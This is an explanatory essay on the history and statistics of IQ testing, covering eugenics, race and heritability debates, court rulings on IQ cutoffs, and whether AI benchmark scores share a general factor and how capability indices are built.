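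Congress set quotas by nationality instead of adopting the kind of test that Laughlin recommended, so a highly intelligent Italian had no better chance of admission than any other Italian. It had already introduced quotas in 1921, two years before Brigham's book. *The Role of the Eugenics Movement* (Pérez-Fernández, López-Muñoz and Peñaranda-Ortega, 2026) therefore probably goes too far, in the case of immigration, in describing psychology's support for such laws as crucial. Winston accepts that the law would have passed without any test data. But the scores did help its supporters present a preference for northern Europeans as a scientific finding.

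### Jensen, *The Bell Curve* and heritability

Interest in ranking European nationalities faded in the 1930s, but the argument about Black and white Americans continued. In the 1950s and 1960s Henry Garrett, a former president of the American Psychological Association, used test scores to oppose school integration. The subject returned to mainstream psychology in 1969, when Arthur Jensen argued in the Harvard Educational Review that extra schooling for poor children had apparently failed. He thought genes partly explained the gap in average IQ between Black and white Americans, which was then about 15 points. In *The Bell Curve* (1994), Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray also wrote that genes probably contributed to the gap.

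These arguments drew on the high heritability of IQ. Heritability is the share of the differences between people within a group that is genetic. The geneticist Richard Lewontin explained in 1970 why it doesn't tell us the cause of a difference between groups. Suppose we divide a sack of mixed seed at random between two trays. In the tray with good soil, the plants grow to 90, 100 and 110 cm. The other tray lacks a nutrient, and its plants grow to 60, 70 and 80 cm. All the plants within a tray have the same soil, so their differences are entirely genetic and heritability is 100%. Yet the soil causes the whole 30 cm gap between the trays' average heights.

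Jensen persuaded many psychologists that IQ tests were not biased against Black Americans. Even if he was right, an unbiased test can still reflect the effects of an unequal environment.

Jensen knew about Lewontin's point and had a stronger argument. If heritability within each group is 0.8, the environment accounts for 20% of the variance, and its effects have a standard deviation of √0.2 × 15, or 6.7 IQ points. To produce a gap of 15 points, the average environments of the two groups would have to be 2.2 standard deviations apart. Only about one Black American in 75 would then have an environment as good as the white average, which Jensen found implausible.

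The calculation assumes that whatever separates the groups also varies within them. In the seed example, the missing nutrient affects every plant in the tray equally, so it doesn't add to the differences within the tray. James Flynn pointed out that something similar must have happened over time, because average scores rose much too fast during the twentieth century for genetic change to explain the rise. Jensen's method would have ruled out an environmental cause for that rise too. The calculation is also sensitive to the heritability figure. If heritability is 0.5, the required difference between environments drops to 1.4 standard deviations.

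In 1996 a task force of the American Psychological Association concluded that the available evidence did not support a genetic explanation of the gap in average IQ scores between Black and white Americans. Neither high heritability nor a fair test is enough to show that the gap is genetic.

### What did the harm, and would several scores have prevented it?

Binet and Goddard used nearly the same test. Binet thought a low score meant that a child needed different teaching, while Goddard thought it meant that an adult should live in an institution and not have children. The main difference was that Goddard believed the test measured something fixed and hereditary. The official argument for sterilization depended on that belief, because sterilizing people can't prevent a deficiency that their children wouldn't inherit.

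Prejudice often came before the numbers. Galton had ranked races without any tests, and Bache took slow reactions as a sign of superiority when white people had them. Facing History and Ourselves' *Challenging Racist Assumptions* records that in a 1924 review of Brigham's book, the educator Horace Mann Bond complained that people were turning test results into propaganda. But scores made such people's prejudice look like neutral measurement. Many who would have distrusted a politician's opinion of Italians were probably more willing to believe a table of averages.

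A ranking alone doesn't require anyone to act, but cutoffs did a different kind of damage because officials could use them to detain or sterilize everyone below a certain score. Goddard's two scales show how much depended on where someone set the cutoff. American courts later faced the same problem when they had to decide what they could determine from an IQ score.

Reporting several scores would have made some of this ranking and exclusion harder. Brigham could not have ranked the nationalities so easily if their order had differed from test to test, and he retracted his work partly because he had added up scores that didn't belong together. If Goddard had reported which kinds of question the immigrants failed, readers might have noticed that many were simply giving short definitions.

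But people also used claims about separate abilities to justify exclusion. Jensen argued that Black children were weaker at abstract thinking but not at memorizing, which implied that they needed a different kind of schooling. Garrett testified that Black pupils should have separate schools to develop their "special talents" in music and athletics. In Carrie Buck's case, there was other evidence of her ability, because she had made normal progress at school until her foster parents took her out. But her lawyer, a friend of the law's supporters, called no witnesses.

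## How courts have treated cutoffs on an IQ score

Under the eugenic laws, officials could use a low IQ score to help justify locking someone up or sterilizing them. Since the 1970s, American courts have had to decide whether other legal rights may depend on whether a person's IQ is above or below a cutoff. In schools, a low score could send a child to a class that few pupils ever left, and in murder cases it can keep a defendant from being executed.

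### Special classes in California and Chicago

In 1971 Black schoolchildren in San Francisco sued over California's special classes for the "educable mentally retarded". Schools could place children in these classes if they scored low on an IQ test and a psychologist's examination supported the result. In *Larry P. v. Riles*, federal judge Robert Peckham (1979) found that the classes taught few academic skills, so pupils fell further and further behind. In the city of Riverside, fewer than 20% ever returned to regular classes. By the state's figures for 1976–77, Black children made up 10% of California's pupils but about 25% of those in the special classes.

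The state had already tried a lower cutoff. Districts used to admit children with scores up to a limit between 75 and 85, until a 1970 law lowered it to about 70. Enrolment fell from about 57,000 to 19,000 in eight years, but the proportion of Black children hardly changed.

Given the 15-point gap in average scores, a lower cutoff was unlikely to reduce that share. If Black and white children's scores follow bell curves with averages of 85 and 100, then 37% of Black children and 9% of white children score below 80, a ratio of about four to one. Lowering the cutoff to 70 reduces those figures to 16% and 2% but raises the ratio to about seven to one.

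Peckham ruled that California had violated federal civil rights law and the Constitution. State officials had drawn up their list of approved tests in a few weeks, mainly by finding out which ones districts already used. Nobody had shown that the tests were valid for deciding who belonged in these classes. Peckham also thought the tests were culturally biased. The expected answer to one question, about what to do if a much smaller child starts a fight, was not to hit back. Black six- and seven-year-olds missed it more than twice as often as white children. He banned schools from using IQ tests to place Black children in these classes without the court's approval, but said he was not making a final judgment on the tests' scientific validity.

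The tests may have mattered less than the ruling implies. After California stopped using them for these placements in 1975, the Black share of new placements fell only from 50% to 46% in the 20 districts with most of the state's Black pupils. Peckham considered this consistent with his view that the tests contributed to the imbalance, but most of it evidently had other causes.

Peckham extended the ban in 1986 to Black children referred for any kind of special education. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that a mother who wanted to know why her son was struggling received a letter saying he could not take an IQ test because he was Black. According to Education Week (1994), a group of Black parents challenged the extension, and Peckham reversed it in 1992. The 1979 order still stands, although the category of pupils it covered no longer exists. The state memorandum *Special Education Assessment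 of African American Students* (Calomese, 2022) adds that no single measure may now determine whether a child has a disability.

A Chicago judge reached the opposite conclusion from similar facts. Black children were 62% of the city's pupils and 82% of those in its special classes. Grady (1980), in *Parents in Action on Special Ed.(Pase) v. Hannon*, found the expert witnesses unconvincing, so he went through the three tests question by question. He identified nine items that he considered biased or suspect, including "What is the color of rubies?" and the question about the smaller child. He thought a child was very unlikely to be wrongly placed in a special class because of so few items, since psychologists also considered other evidence. He attributed the gap in scores mainly to the effects of poverty on children's early development.

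A judge can't reliably spot bias by reading the questions, though Grady was more careful than some of the lawyers, who had ignored them. Researchers would need to compare how Black and white children with the same overall ability answered each question, and Grady noted that nobody had done an extensive study like this. He also seems too confident in the other evidence. The two children who brought the case were of normal intelligence and had learning disabilities, yet they had spent several years in the special classes.

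### Atkins, Hall and the error in a score

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court banned the execution of people with intellectual disabilities because it considered them less to blame for their crimes and less likely to be deterred by the threat of execution. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause’s Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) explains that the Court left it to the states to decide who qualifies. The Court did cite medical definitions with three parts: intellectual functioning well below average, serious limitations in everyday skills such as communication and self-care, and onset before age 18. States commonly set the cutoff for the first part at an IQ of about 70, which is two standard deviations below average. About 2% of people score lower.

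A person's score varies a little from one test to the next. Psychologists define the true score as the average someone would get over a very large number of independent tests. The standard error of measurement describes how far single scores typically fall from it:

standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

If a test has a reliability of 0.97, the standard error is 15 × √0.03, or 2.6 points. About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true score, or about five points either way. Someone who scores 72 therefore has an error band from 67 to 77.

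With a rigid cutoff, chance can decide such cases, because a defendant whose true score is 68 will score above 70 about 22% of the time. Florida nevertheless refused to hear other evidence of disability unless a defendant had a score of 70 or below. Freddie Lee Hall, who was on death row there, had seven valid scores between 71 and 80.

In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Court rejected Florida's rule because it didn't account for the error in the scores and treated them as conclusive, when experts would also consider how the person functions. "Intellectual disability is a condition, not a number," the Court wrote. If the error band around a defendant's score reaches 70, he must have the chance to present other evidence of intellectual disability. A defendant who scores 72 can therefore still present that evidence, but his score alone doesn't establish that he is disabled. If we know nothing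 else about him, the chance that his true score is 70 or lower is about 22%.

### How to combine five scores

An Alabama court sentenced Joseph Smith to death for a murder in 1997. Across five IQ tests, he scored 75 and 74 at school, 72 in 1998, and 78 and 74 later. A federal judge called it a close case, considered evidence about Smith's everyday life and decided that he was intellectually disabled. Alabama appealed, and the Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) was supposed to settle how courts should consider several scores together.

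The table applies the methods Alabama suggested to Smith's scores and to a set that Chief Justice John Roberts made up at the hearing: 69, 68, 69, 69 and 75.

| Method | Smith | Roberts's example |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 74 | 69 |
| Average | 74.6 | 70 |
| Highest score | 78 | 75 |
| Overlap of the error bands (five points either way) | 73–77 | 70–73 |

In Roberts's example, the defendant's median and average scores meet a cutoff of 70, but the highest score does not. JURIST's *Hamm v. Smith*, a report on the hearing, says Alabama's lawyer favoured relying heavily on the highest score in that case. Roberts remarked that this might look "a little results-oriented", since the state wanted to average scores when they were above 70 but not when they were below.

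The overlap method also seems to give a more precise score when tests disagree, although disagreement should make a court less certain. Suppose someone scores 68 and 77. The bands are 63–73 and 72–82, so they overlap only between 72 and 73. The method seems to locate the true score to within a point, even though the two tests disagree by nine points.

Averaging sounds safer, but the Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law's *Hamm v. Smith* reports that the main professional association for intellectual disability considers it statistically invalid because of how IQ scores are constructed. An IQ score is a position in a group, and fewer people do badly on five tests than on one. If the tests correlate at 0.8, someone who averages 74.6 on five of them has a combined position of

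100 − 25.4 × √(5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.8)) = 72.3

where 25.4 is the distance of the average score from 100. Psychologists call this a composite score. It is a better summary than the average, but a court needs to know how strongly the tests correlate before it can calculate one.

Every method in the table puts Smith above 70, and so does the composite under this assumption. The choice of method therefore mattered less than whether a court could decide his case on scores alone.

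### Why more tests don't remove every error

Averaging several scores reduces random errors, such as lucky guesses, because they partly cancel out. It does nothing about an error that affects all the scores equally. Out-of-date norms, for example, raise every score because of the Flynn effect. If the random error has a standard deviation of 3 points and the shared error one of 2, the standard error of the average is

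√(2² + 3² ÷ number of tests)

| Number of tests | 95% band, random error only | 95% band, with shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±5.9 | ±7.1 |
| 5 | ±2.6 | ±4.7 |
| 20 | ±1.3 | ±4.1 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±3.9 |

With random error only, the band around Smith's average runs from 72.0 to 77.2, which excludes 70. With a shared error of this size, it runs from 69.9 to 79.3 and just reaches the cutoff. (The shared error is invented, and nobody established how large it was in Smith's case.)

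The Court had made the same point in *Hall*, where it warned that even consistent scores aren't conclusive, because examiners might give tests in a consistently flawed way. Justice Samuel Alito replies in *Hamm* that a defendant can ask a court to disregard a flawed test. That works if someone has noticed the flaw, but comparing five similar scores won't expose an error they all share.

### Predictable rules or clinical judgement

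On 21 May 2026 the Supreme Court voted five to four to dismiss the case, saying it should not have agreed to hear it. The ruling in Smith's favour therefore stands, and courts still have no set method for combining scores.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the dismissal. She pointed out that no expert at Smith's hearing had combined his scores by any of the methods Alabama now proposed. As far as she could tell, no state legislature or appeals court had required any of those methods either. She also defended the federal judge's approach of considering the scores, their error bands and everyday functioning together. Medical organizations say that an IQ score alone can't establish a diagnosis, because someone who scores above 70 may function no better in daily life than people who score lower.

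Alito wrote the main dissent. Justice Clarence Thomas joined all of it and also argued that the Court should overrule *Atkins*. Roberts and Justice Neil Gorsuch joined most of Alito's opinion, but not the part criticizing how the lower courts had analyzed Smith's scores.

Alito argues that a cutoff makes decisions predictable and limits judges' discretion. Without one, he says, a defendant's life will depend on which expert a judge happens to believe. The federal judge had admitted that Smith's case largely depended on which expert to believe. Alito also objects that the lower courts relied on facts, such as Smith's failure to keep a bank account, that have little to do with how much he was to blame for a murder.

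Alito is right that one low score shouldn't outweigh all the others. He imagines a defendant who scored 71 on one test and between the 80s and 100 on 11 others. The 71 would almost certainly be a fluke. He is also right that Smith had to show that his IQ was probably 70 or lower, not just that it could be. Alito adds that higher scores tend to be more accurate, since tiredness, anxiety and faking all lower a score. But out-of-date norms and practice on similar tests can raise a score, so using only the highest would also introduce bias.

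Clinical judgement can support or weaken a claim of intellectual disability. The state's own expert gave Smith a test on which he scored 74, but concluded, partly from how Smith came across in person, that his real ability was in the low average range. Smith also read at the level of a 16- or 17-year-old, which the expert considered inconsistent with intellectual disability. Smith's school record, his family's testimony and his difficulty living independently supported the claim. Careful psychologists could weigh this evidence differently, and the experts in the case did.

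That discretion remains under a cutoff, because someone still has to choose the tests, the norms and how to combine scores. The compromise in *Hall* is reasonable. Scores can settle the clear cases, while people near the cutoff get a fuller examination. States could make that examination more predictable by deciding in advance how experts should assess everyday skills.

### Adjusting scores by race

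In several states, including Texas and Florida, prosecution experts have argued for raising the IQ scores of Black or Latino defendants. They call this "ethnic adjustment" and justify it by saying that the tests underestimate people from these groups. Raising a score from 65 to 75 could make a defendant eligible for execution.

Peckham had also believed that IQ tests underestimated Black children, but he used this to protect them from a damaging label, while ethnic adjustment uses much the same claim to take protection away from defendants. It also assumes that a gap between group averages shows how wrong one person's score is, which it can't. If poverty or poor schooling has held back a defendant's development, the resulting disability is real, and adding points to his score won't improve his reasoning. California banned ethnic adjustment in 2020.

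The National Football League's settlement with former players who had suffered concussions had a similar problem. To decide who should receive money for dementia, examiners compared a player's test scores with the scores they would have expected if he didn't have it. They often used norms that assumed a lower starting point for Black players. Suppose two men both score 80, but the norms predict 100 for the white player and 90 for the Black player. The white player seems to have lost 20 points and the Black player only 10, so the Black player is less likely to qualify. Two Black former players sued in 2020. The following year, the league agreed to drop the race-based norms and to let players have their tests rescored if their claims had failed because of those norms.

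## Whether AI benchmark scores share one common factor

Psychologists have studied how people's abilities correlate for about a century. Researchers began similar work on AI language models around 2023, using the psychologists' method but with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. They make a table with a row for every model and a column for every benchmark, convert the scores in each column to standard deviations from the average, and calculate the correlation between every pair of benchmarks.

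As with human test scores, positive correlations among benchmark scores guarantee a general factor, so finding one tells us very little. We learn more by asking how much of the variation between models the factor describes, and what causes it.

### The first studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. Most of the models were from the time of GPT-3 and are long obsolete. Scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, a little higher than is typical for people. Burnell and colleagues settled on three factors: comprehension, which accounted for 33% of the differences in scores; language modelling (predicting the next word of a text), which accounted for 31%; and reasoning, which accounted for 17%.

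Their statistical model fitted the data poorly, which is unsurprising with so few AI models. But one result shows that a single score can hide differences between abilities. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50).

Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. The models' scores on 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, and one general factor accounted for about 66% of the differences in scores, compared with 40 to 50% in people. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on the factor, with diminishing returns. Ilić and Gignac called the factor "artificial general ability"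 because they weren't sure that it reflected intelligence rather than achievement, a doubt Gignac and Szodorai had raised about AI in general.

Epoch AI also found a typical correlation of 0.73 among the benchmarks it tracks. Benchmarks from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, had a median correlation of 0.79, not much higher than the median of 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories. Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that if a mathematics benchmark correlates with a history quiz about as strongly as with another mathematics benchmark, we have little evidence that it measures mathematical ability in particular.

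### One large factor in 2026

Newer studies have mostly found an even stronger general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 75% of the differences between 156 models on ten benchmarks, and that every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor. The paper describes this as partly a flaw in the benchmarks, since many of them seem to measure the same thing.

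*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) is the most careful analysis so far. Zhu used a leaderboard on which the company Artificial Analysis tests every model in the same way. The data covered 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, where a configuration is one model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. Only 96 configurations had scores on all 12 benchmarks, so Zhu tested the main hypotheses on those.

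All 66 pairs of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. The first component, which is the weighted total of the scores that captures as much of the differences in them as possible, accounted for 79% of those differences. The two figures are close because the component's share mostly follows from the average correlation, as in Shalizi's simulation.

### Later models are better at everything

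Benchmark scores can correlate strongly even if the abilities they measure are unrelated. Suppose four models from 2023 take a mathematics test and a law test. Each model scores 10 or 20 on each test, and each of the four possible combinations occurs once. Four models from 2026 follow the same pattern with scores of 70 or 80. Within each group, the correlation between the two tests is zero. Across all eight models, it is 0.97, because the newer models beat the older ones on both tests.

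Psychologists would have the same problem if they gave a set of tests to children aged 4 to 16 and ignored their ages. The oldest would beat the youngest at vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzles, so the general factor would mostly measure age. IQ tests avoid this by comparing children with others of the same age.

Researchers can make a similar adjustment for AI models. For each benchmark, they predict a model's score from its release date and keep only the difference between the actual score and the prediction. A positive difference means the model did better than was typical for its time. They then repeat the factor analysis on these differences.

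When Zhu did this, the first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. These are shares of what the benchmarks have in common, in a three-factor analysis, so they aren't comparable with the 79%. The 95% interval for the 14.9-point drop runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, so it includes no change. Zhu had decided in advance that only a drop of at least 15 points would count as support for the hypothesis, and reported that the result narrowly missed this threshold. When Zhu kept only one configuration per model, which left 89 models, the drop was 24.1 points.

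*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found a similar change in a smaller sample of 19 models and five benchmarks. After adjustment for release date, the first component explained 77% of the differences in scores, down from 90%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, averaging 0.71. So release dates probably inflate the general factor, but neither study suggests that they produce all of it.

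Model size could have the same effect as release date, since larger models also tend to do better at everything. Kearns had data on 4,395 models and 19 tasks, from spotting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. After Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's number of parameters, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about the same as for people.

Kearns goes further and calls the dominant factor an illusory stand-in for size. In the original analysis, that factor described 72% of what the tasks had in common. When Kearns included size, the largest factor described only 41%. But Kearns had also converted the scores to a different scale, and with the new scale alone, the largest factor again described 41%. The change of scale therefore seems to explain the drop better than size does.

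Adjusting for date or size can't show whether AI models have a general ability. If better training methods or larger networks give newer models a real general ability, the adjustment removes part of it. The adjusted figures show only how far models of the same age or size differ along a single dimension, which is what a company choosing between this month's models needs to know.

### Did the general factor peak in 2024?

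Another way to limit the effect of release dates is to analyse only models from the same period. Krakauer did this with four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

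Krakauer's explanation is that companies at first all built larger versions of the same kind of model, so every ability improved together. They then began to specialize, for example in models that reason at length before answering.

This explanation is plausible, but the samples are tiny. With only four models, random scores on four benchmarks would produce a first component of roughly 60% on average, so the 64% is weak evidence either way. Krakauer acknowledges that the last period has too few models for a statistical test. The earlier drop, from 92% to 80%, is based on 15 models, and one or two unusual ones could account for much of it.

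Krakauer also argues that AI models trade some abilities off against others. After the first component was removed from the five-benchmark data, the ten correlations between benchmarks averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. But removing that component almost guarantees negative correlations. It takes away each model's overall level, so scores above that level on some benchmarks must be roughly offset by scores below it on others. With five benchmarks, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

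The remaining correlations include 0.59 between competition mathematics and difficult science questions, and 0.53 between school arithmetic and programming. These pairs may share something beyond the general factor, though 19 models are too few to be confident.

### Why researchers count different numbers of factors

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, including everyday language, long documents, specialist knowledge and precision. Burnell and colleagues had found three, Kearns used five, and Zhu found one. The studies used different models and tasks, and also different rules for deciding how many factors to keep.

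An analysis of 12 benchmarks always produces 12 components. Each has an eigenvalue, a number that shows how much of the differences it accounts for. The 12 eigenvalues add up to 12, so a component with an eigenvalue of 1 accounts for as much as one average benchmark. In Zhu's data, the largest eigenvalue is 9.53, which is 79% of 12, and the next is 0.91. Common rules give different answers for these same data:

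| Rule | What it keeps | Number kept |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser's rule | Components with an eigenvalue above 1 | 1 |
| Parallel analysis | Components larger than 95% of those that random numbers produce | 1 |
| 85% threshold | Enough components to account for 85% of the differences | 2 |
| Bayesian information criterion | The number of factors with the best balance between fit and simplicity | 4 |

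All of these rules are reasonable. Parallel analysis tests whether a component is too large to be due to chance, while the Bayesian criterion keeps even a small factor if it improves the fit enough. Zhu prefers parallel analysis because it is stricter when the benchmarks are this strongly correlated.

Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis agree here, but they can disagree in small samples. In Krakauer's analysis of nine models on six benchmarks, the second eigenvalue was 1.49. Kaiser's rule would keep that component because its eigenvalue is above 1. Parallel analysis rejects it because 5% of randomly shuffled tables produced a second eigenvalue above 1.92.

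Maimon and colleagues chose eight factors by combining Kaiser's rule with an 85% threshold. Kaiser's rule, which keeps components with eigenvalues above 1, is lenient here because random scores for 60 models on 44 tasks would give more than a dozen such components. Maimon and colleagues also assumed that the factors were uncorrelated, as Thurstone had in 1938, so their model could not include a general factor above the eight.

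The eight factors reappeared when 30% of the models or any single task was left out, so the groups of tasks are probably not flukes. But stable groups are also compatible with a general factor, as Holzinger and Harman's reanalysis of Thurstone's data showed.

### Do several factors predict better than one?

Zhu also tested whether a single number predicts scores well enough to be useful, which counting factors can't show. Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid work, such as handling a bank's customer requests. Zhu hid one of these four at a time and tried to predict each model's score on it from the other 11 benchmarks, summarizing those 11 either as a simple average or as three factors. To keep the test fair, Zhu calculated the factors on some of the models and made predictions for the rest.

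The simple average accounted for 77.1% of the differences in scores on the hidden benchmarks, and the three factors for 80.8%. Release date and basic facts about scale together accounted for 45.9%. The advantage of three factors over one average is small, but its 95% interval excludes zero. The three factors also predicted scores slightly better on the eight benchmarks that aren't work-related.

These results come from linear methods, which multiply each factor by a weight and add the products. Zhu also tried two tree-based methods, which sort models into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions. The simple average predicted better than the factors on all four benchmarks when Zhu used the tree-based methods. The linear methods deserve more trust because they made smaller errors overall, but the factors' advantage isn't secure if it depends on the choice of method.

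This is good evidence for a limited version of the usefulness claim. One number contains most of the information that the other benchmarks provide about a new one, at least when the models span a wide range of ability. The evidence is weaker for using the number to choose between two leading models, because they differ much less overall and their particular strengths matter more. Zhu predicted benchmarks only from other benchmarks, so the results don't show how well either method would predict performance in a real job.

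### Deep or contingent?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that could produce a large general factor. In the "deep" world, the common-cause claim holds for AI models, and a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything.

In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities. Developers have to work on each one separately, and they do because customers want models that can write, program and solve equations. Each new model is then better than the last at all of these, so the scores correlate. As in Thomson's model, there is no general ability, but here the correlations come from what companies decide to work on rather than from overlap between the tests.

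Benchmark scores look about the same in both worlds, so we can't tell from the size of the general factor which one we live in. Epoch AI looked for clues in the variation that the general factor doesn't explain. In its data, the first component accounted for about half of the variation in scores, and the second was only just larger than chance would produce. Models scored high on the second component if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI named this component "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

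Anthropic had concentrated on programming and on models that act on their own, and its models at the time were not as exceptional at advanced mathematics. Such specialization should be difficult in the deep world. The models in this analysis are now old, but in September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 still led GPT-6 Astra on software engineering while trailing it overall.

Epoch AI considers this only slight evidence for the contingent world. It finds developers' heavy spending on specialized training data more persuasive, since they would have less reason to buy exercises for each industry if training on one skill improved all the others. But the spending isn't conclusive, because specialized exercises might also improve other skills.

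General ability probably explains some, but not all, of the correlation between AI benchmark scores. Training on ordinary text gave language models many skills that nobody had trained separately, which would be strange if every ability needed its own work. But Krakauer points out that models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and that companies optimize their models for well-known benchmarks. Both practices could make scores rise together without any general ability.

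Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual task they have not trained on, to see whether the results follow the general factor. Outsiders would struggle to do this because they don't know what the training data contained. Developers could run a more direct experiment that psychologists can't run on people. They could take two copies of the same model, give one extra training in mathematics, and check whether it also improves at law. If it improved only at mathematics and closely related tasks, a strong version of the deep explanation would be hard to defend.

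### Why a chatbot's IQ score is hard to interpret

Factor studies compare AI models with one another, but a chatbot's score on an IQ test made for people depends on a human comparison group. If a chatbot gets as many puzzles right as a person with an IQ of 130, it is accurate to say that it did better on those puzzles than about 98% of people.

Treating a chatbot's IQ score of 130 like a person's can lead to wrong predictions about its other abilities. If two abilities correlate at 0.5 among people, those who score 130 on one will score 115 on the other, on average. That prediction comes from data on people, so we have no reason to expect it to hold for the chatbot, which might do far better than 115 on the second test or fail it completely.

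Comparing chatbots' ability with people's requires measurement invariance, just as comparing groups of Army recruits did. Psychologists check it with a model close to Spearman's:

score = baseline + loading × ability + specific part and error

The baseline is the score we expect from someone of average human ability. Invariance requires the same tests to measure the same abilities in both groups, with the same loadings and baselines. Suppose people have a baseline of 20 points and a loading of 5. Ignoring the last term, a person with 30 points is two standard deviations above average, an IQ of 130. Now suppose chatbots have the same loading but a baseline of 28, because they have read thousands of similar questions. A chatbot with 30 points is then only 0.4 standard deviations above average, an IQ of 106, but under the human norms its IQ would still be 130.

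Nobody knows the right baseline for chatbots, so we can't simply correct the score. The test also may not measure the same ability in chatbots as in people. When a psychologist reads out a string of digits, a person has to hold them in memory. A chatbot can look back at the digits in its input, much like a person copying them from a sheet of paper, so a perfect score is little evidence of memory in the human sense.

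A low score can mislead too. In the n-back task, a person sees a series of letters and has to say whether each one matches the letter shown a certain number of steps earlier. One study found that GPT-3.5 did worse as the number of steps increased and attributed this to a limited working memory like ours. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) later tested a range of open models and found that poor results came at least partly from failing to understand the task or to keep following the instructions. These models are old now, but a psychologist would also doubt a low score from a person who had misheard the instructions.

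Abilities also seem to group differently in AI models than in people. Ilić and Gignac chose their tests to represent four broad human abilities, but in the AI models, reading and writing ability merged with specialized knowledge into a single factor. Partly for this reason, Kearns warns against applying whole theories of human ability to AI. People also don't have a parameter count that predicts their scores, and companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, so the published models may not be a representative sample.

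A chatbot may also have trained on published puzzles and their solutions, or on many close imitations. Test publishers try to keep IQ questions secret because the norms apply only to people who haven't seen the answers. If a chatbot has trained on such material, its score would be as hard to interpret as those of the two students who practised repeating digits for about 250 hours.

Examiners can check whether a chatbot has memorized answers by writing new puzzles of the same kind and seeing whether its score drops. If it doesn't, the chatbot can probably solve puzzles of that kind. They would still need evidence from AI models, rather than from people, to predict what else it can do.

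## How single-number AI indices are built and what they leave out

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so several organisations publish a capability index, which is one number computed from an AI model's scores on many benchmarks. They compute it in different ways and don't always agree on which model is best.

### Why researchers want an index

A benchmark can only separate models within a certain range of ability. The first GPT model and the much better GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o1 and its successor o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) uses these examples to explain why researchers struggle to follow progress over several years. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score too high for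 it to separate them. Zhu cites a review of 60 benchmarks in which nearly half were saturated.

An index can cover a longer period than a single benchmark because it combines old, easy benchmarks with new, hard ones. For example, GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months.

Ho and colleagues also used their index to estimate that the leading models improved almost twice as fast after the spring of 2024 as before. An earlier study of the length of tasks that AI can complete had found a similar change. That agreement matters because the method Ho and colleagues used to detect acceleration reported it, on average, 38% of the time in simulated data that had none.

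### The model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index comes from a formula that Ho and colleagues developed with funding from Google DeepMind, two of whose researchers were co-authors:

predicted score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%.

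Ho and colleagues estimated a capability of 2.65 for GPT-5 and 1.60 for GPT-4. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4. For GPT-5, 4 × (2.65 − 2) = 2.6, which gives a predicted score of 93%. For GPT-4, 4 × (1.60 − 2) = −1.6, which gives 17%. A benchmark with the same difficulty but a slope of 1 would separate the two models much less, with predicted scores of 66% and 40%.

This is close to the Rasch model, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so a computer searches for the values that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones.

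The formula can compare two models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, a new model scores 50% on a hard one, and a third model scores 90% on the easy benchmark and 10% on the hard one. If both slopes are 4, the third model is 0.55 above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 0.55 below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore 1.1 higher on the scale than the easy one, and the new model is 1.1 above the old one, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

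Ho and colleagues needed many such connections because they had only 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. By June 2026, Epoch AI was using 41 benchmarks.

The zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary. If we add 10 to every capability and difficulty, the differences between them stay the same, so the predictions do too. The predictions also stay the same if we double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope. GPT-5's score of 2.65 and GPT-4's score of 1.60 therefore don't mean that GPT-5 is 66% more capable. If we added 10 to both scores, GPT-5's would be 9% higher.

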